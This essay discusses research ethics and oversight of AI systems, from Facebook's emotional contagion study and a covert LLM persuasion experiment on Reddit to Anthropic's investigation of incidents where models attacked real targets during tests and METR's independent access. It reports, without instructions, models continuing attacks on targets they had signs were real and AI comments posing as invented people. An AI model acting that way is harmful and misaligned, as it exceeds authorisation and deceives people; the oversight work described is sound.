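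In 2014, people objected strongly to an experiment Facebook had run on its users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the test, which involved 689,003 users in January 2012. For one week, Facebook left some posts with positive or negative words out of users' News Feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, a drop of about 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones.

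The researchers wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Critics replied that hardly anyone reads such policies and that accepting one is not informed consent to having one's mood manipulated. The journal that published the study added a statement of concern that the researchers might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Kramer defended the study's aim of learning whether Facebook made people feel worse, but admitted that the paper's benefits might not have justified the anxiety it caused.

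The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended this kind of research. Facebook already decided which posts people saw, and it could have changed the selection for everyone without studying the effect. In her view, a company may treat its users better by testing a doubtful practice on some of them than by imposing it on all of them. This argument is persuasive when the choice is between two ordinary versions of a product, but weaker when a researcher creates a condition that the company would otherwise have had no reason to offer.

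From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more intrusive experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They secretly posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some were written in the voice of invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. In one condition, a second model used people's earlier posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, so that the first could tailor its argument to them.

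The researchers' draft reported that the AI-written comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers said they had read each comment for possible harm before posting it. They argued that the danger of AI persuasion made the study important and that telling people about the AI would have defeated its purpose. The forum's moderators objected that its rules require users to disclose AI-written comments and that nobody had agreed to take part. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

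The moderators pointed to a less harmful alternative from OpenAI, which had taken existing posts from the same forum, had its models write replies, and asked human judges to compare them with the original human replies. This replay deceived nobody on the forum, but it measured how persuasive the judges found the arguments, not whether the people who held the opinions changed their minds. The Zurich design came closer to measuring that, though it is hard to see why the researchers could not have recruited volunteers who knew that some of their opponents might be machines.

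Reading logs also raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. A live experiment raises a further concern because it changes the responses they get. A user may be content for a company to analyse her conversations but still object if it gives her a deliberately more flattering model. A company can ask for the two permissions separately, and ask for explicit consent whenever an experiment could plausibly make someone worse off.

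### Who can do what

The available methods depend on who holds the records, the model and the relationship with users:

| | Recorded behaviour | Replays and edits | Live experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Its own products' logs, within its promises to customers | Any model it has kept, usually with the full chain of thought | Models, prompts and tools for its own users |
| Company that builds a product on the model | Its own users' conversations | Models available through the API | Prompts, tools and choice of model for its own users |
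| Independent researcher | Public or donated transcripts | Open models and models available through the API | Volunteers whom the researcher recruits |

A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model can randomise its own system prompt and observe how customers respond, though it cannot examine how the developer trained the model. Independent researchers can replay public chat data, but they seldom have current transcripts of agents at work, and a developer may withdraw the model they want to study.

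Anthropic's inquiry into its four incidents shows how much more a developer can do. The company found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to about 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company also reran the models from points in the incident transcripts, edited the evidence in their contexts, examined their internal activity and searched training data for the source of the behaviour.

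The reruns changed Anthropic's conclusions. In July, it had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. It had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, and in September it admitted that this evidence did not justify such a strong claim. When the investigators made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

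Another model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. The model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the company thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. Somebody with only the original transcript might have credited the model with good judgement.

### Independent investigations

METR published a proposal in July 2026 that would give outsiders some of the same abilities. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

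The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents. They would also ask whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, which they could not learn from a transcript. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedy would address it.

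For this work, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with classifiers. The most thorough investigations could include ablations, in which someone removes part of the training data and measures how the resulting model differs. Because an ablation changes the training, it could test explanations that editing a conversation cannot. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower ones to provide basic facts sooner.

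Companies have reason to hesitate, because details that explain an incident may also help competitors. Critics worry more about independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. After the Hugging Face attack, METR got six days at OpenAI and no access to the main model involved, far less than it had proposed.

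METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the four incidents. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks initially, and the two sides can extend it. It was useful before the investigation was complete, because Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set that its own search had missed.

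In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly.

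METR still cannot see customer data. This protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations, and it matters little for the four incidents, which occurred in tests. But as a result, even the outsiders with the most access cannot check Anthropic's claims about ordinary customer traffic against the original records.

The right to publish is also less useful if the company redacts the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main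 conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know they have to take part of the argument on trust.

That assessment appeared on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents. If the eight weeks began with the September announcement, they ended on 4 November. On 23 November, METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, contained no report on the Claude incidents. The list also omits METR's Hugging Face report, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the findings were still unpublished.
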